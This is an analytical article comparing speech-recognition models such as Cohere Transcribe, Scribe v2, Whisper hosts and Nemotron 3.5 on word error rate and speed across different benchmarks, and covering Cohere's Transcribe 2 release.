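AgentTalk is Artificial Analysis' own collection of speech for testing voice agents. The other two are public sets from the leaderboard, with corrected reference transcripts. The results below include models released as late as the end of October 2026.

| Model | Index, WER (%) | Seconds of audio transcribed per second |
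|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview | 1.7 | 21 |
| Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 | 2.0 | 310 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 2.2 | 78 |
| Mistral Voxtral Small | 2.8 | 58 |
| Zoom Scribe V2 Pro | 2.8 | 126 |
| NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe | 3.4 | 64 |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3, hosted by fal.ai | 4.1 | 106 |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | 4.3 | 8 |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3, hosted by Together AI | 4.5 | 239 |
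| Cohere Transcribe (March version) | 4.6 | 71 |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3, hosted by Replicate | 10.1 | 3 |

Artificial Analysis lists 62 combinations of model and host, and 42 of them have a lower error rate than Transcribe. Many of those 42 are newer than Transcribe, but Scribe v2, Canary Qwen and two of the three versions of Whisper were already available in March. Transcribe makes more than twice as many errors as Scribe v2 on Artificial Analysis, but 7 percent fewer in the main table of the Open ASR Leaderboard.

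The choice of test sets explains some of this. Among the seven models in Cohere's launch table, Transcribe had the lowest error rate only on AMI's meetings and LibriSpeech's audiobooks, and the index includes neither. If the leaderboard had averaged only VoxPopuli and Earnings22, Transcribe would have placed sixth of the seven, ahead of Whisper, with an error rate of 8.4 percent. Correcting the transcripts puts Transcribe further behind, because it repeats VoxPopuli's transcription errors more often than any other model that Lebryk and colleagues tested. The index also uses whole earnings calls where a service can handle them, so it partly measures performance on long recordings.

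How Transcribe compares with Voxtral Small depends heavily on the test. Transcribe makes 18 percent fewer errors in the leaderboard's main table, where Voxtral Small's WER is 6.62 percent, but 64 percent more in Artificial Analysis' index. Mistral's smaller Voxtral model was among those that rarely repeated VoxPopuli's errors, and the same may be true of Voxtral Small.

The three Whisper results all come from the same model, Whisper Large v3, but its error rate ranges from 4.1 to 10.1 percent, presumably because the hosts' software splits and processes the audio differently. Transcribe's 4.6 percent therefore reflects Cohere's online service as well as the model, and running the model with other software could give a better or worse result. Software differences could explain the half-point gap between Transcribe and the best-hosted Whisper, but they would less easily explain the 2.4-point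 gap between Transcribe and Scribe v2.

Transcribe also loses its speed advantage in this comparison. Cohere's service processed 71 seconds of audio per second, slightly less than ElevenLabs' service and less than a third as much as Together AI's service running Whisper. On the leaderboard, which runs every model on the same processor, Transcribe is 3.6 times as fast as Whisper. Customers who want that speed may need to run the model on their own hardware or rent a dedicated installation.

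### Newer models from Transcribe's rivals

Transcribe's lead over Zoom and IBM in March was small enough that a minor improvement could erase it. Zoom has since released Scribe V2 Pro, and IBM has released Granite Speech 4.1 and then 5.0, which had a web browser version by mid-November 2026.

It is uncertain which model first scored below 5.42 percent, and when. The organisers update the leaderboard continuously, and the latest ranking in their paper is from 27 March 2026, a day after Transcribe's release. Granite Speech 4.1 is an obvious candidate because its predecessor was only 0.10 points behind, but a newer version doesn't always have a lower average.

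NVIDIA (2026) released another strong competitor, Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe, on 28 October. It has about 30 billion parameters and uses about 4.3 billion of them for each token, according to TrustList's *Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe 30B-A4B* (2026). The model covers 40 languages, takes recordings of up to an hour and can label speakers and timestamp words. Its weights are open, and the licence allows commercial use. In Artificial Analysis' index it makes about a quarter fewer errors than Cohere Transcribe.

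NVIDIA reports an average WER of 4.62 percent for Nemotron on the leaderboard's multilingual track. This looks worse than Transcribe's 3.83 percent, but NVIDIA's figure covers seven languages and Transcribe's covers five. The scores of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B show how much that changes:

| Model | Five languages, March 2026 (%) | Seven languages, October 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 5.11 | 6.49 |
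| Cohere Transcribe | 3.83 | not listed |
| NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe | not released | 4.62 |

Qwen3-ASR's error rate is 27 percent higher on the larger set of languages. If Transcribe's rose by the same proportion, it would be about 4.9 percent, slightly worse than Nemotron's. This estimate is rough, since models differ in which languages they transcribe poorly. It might not be possible to test Transcribe on the larger set at all if the two added languages include one it doesn't support, such as Hindi. NVIDIA also ran the October tests itself.

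### Transcribe 2

Cohere announced Transcribe 2 on 7 December 2026, just over eight months after the first version. It said the new model had the lowest English WER of any open-weight model on the Open ASR Leaderboard. The March model is also open-weight and on the leaderboard, so by Cohere's own account it no longer ranks first even among open-weight models.

In March, Cohere claimed the lowest error rate of any system, open or closed. Its narrower claim in December suggests that at least one closed service was ahead of the new model. Local Model Watch's *Cohere Transcribe 2 (2B/450M) 音声認識モデル* (2026), a Japanese summary of the model card, supports this reading by reporting that Transcribe 2 comes close to the performance of commercial services, though it doesn't name the ones ahead. If a closed service leads the English table, the March model can be third at best.

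Transcribe 2 has 2 billion parameters, like its predecessor, and keeps the same 14 languages and the Apache 2.0 licence. There is also a smaller model, Transcribe 2 Nano, with 450 million parameters, for phones and other devices with little computing power. Cohere has addressed several of the first version's limitations:

| Limitation of the March model | Transcribe 2 |
|---|---|
| The user has to specify the language | The model can detect it |
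| No timestamps | Timestamps for each word |
| Writes words for silence and background noise | Did so in 0.00 percent of cases in a test without speech (Nano: 0.61 percent) |
| No setting for repetitions and fillers | The user can choose a verbatim or a tidied transcript |

Cohere measured the noise figures itself using HushBench, which tests whether a model invents text when nobody is speaking. If the results hold elsewhere, users may no longer need the separate speech-detection filter that Cohere recommended in March.

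The choice between verbatim and tidied transcripts could also affect the leaderboard score. Verbatim mode should give fewer errors on AMI, whose reference transcripts keep repetitions and false starts. A one-point difference on AMI would change the average of eight test sets by 0.125 points, more than twice Transcribe's lead over Zoom in March.

Local Model Watch also reports average error rates on FLEURS of 2.99 percent for Transcribe 2 and 4.51 percent for Nano. These figures are not comparable with the first version's 3.83 percent on the multilingual track, because they cover all 14 languages, come from only one collection of recordings, and are based on wrong characters instead of wrong words for Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

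Transcribe 2 also ranks first on the Far-field ASR Leaderboard, according to the same summary. That leaderboard uses speech recorded at a distance from the microphone, which is closer to how most people record a meeting than AMI's headset recordings are.

### Comparing averages from different dates

The leaderboard's English averages from different dates are comparable only if they cover the same test sets. The private sets didn't change the average, but the later additions might have. Voice Code Bench is public and belongs to the results for short English clips, but Zhong and Bezzam don't specify whether it counts towards the default average. The organisers could also include the public part of Indian English in that average.

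One extra test set would make a large difference. Whisper's WER on Voice Code Bench is about 10 percent. If that counted as a ninth score, Whisper's average would rise from 7.44 to about 7.7 percent without any change to the model. If Transcribe also scored 10 percent on it, its average would rise from 5.42 to:

(43.38 + 10) / 9 = 5.93 percent

A new model with a nine-set average of 5.6 percent would then be better than Transcribe, although its score would look worse than the 5.42 percent in Cohere's launch announcement. Comparisons of later models with Transcribe should therefore use scores from the same version of the table, with the same test sets selected.
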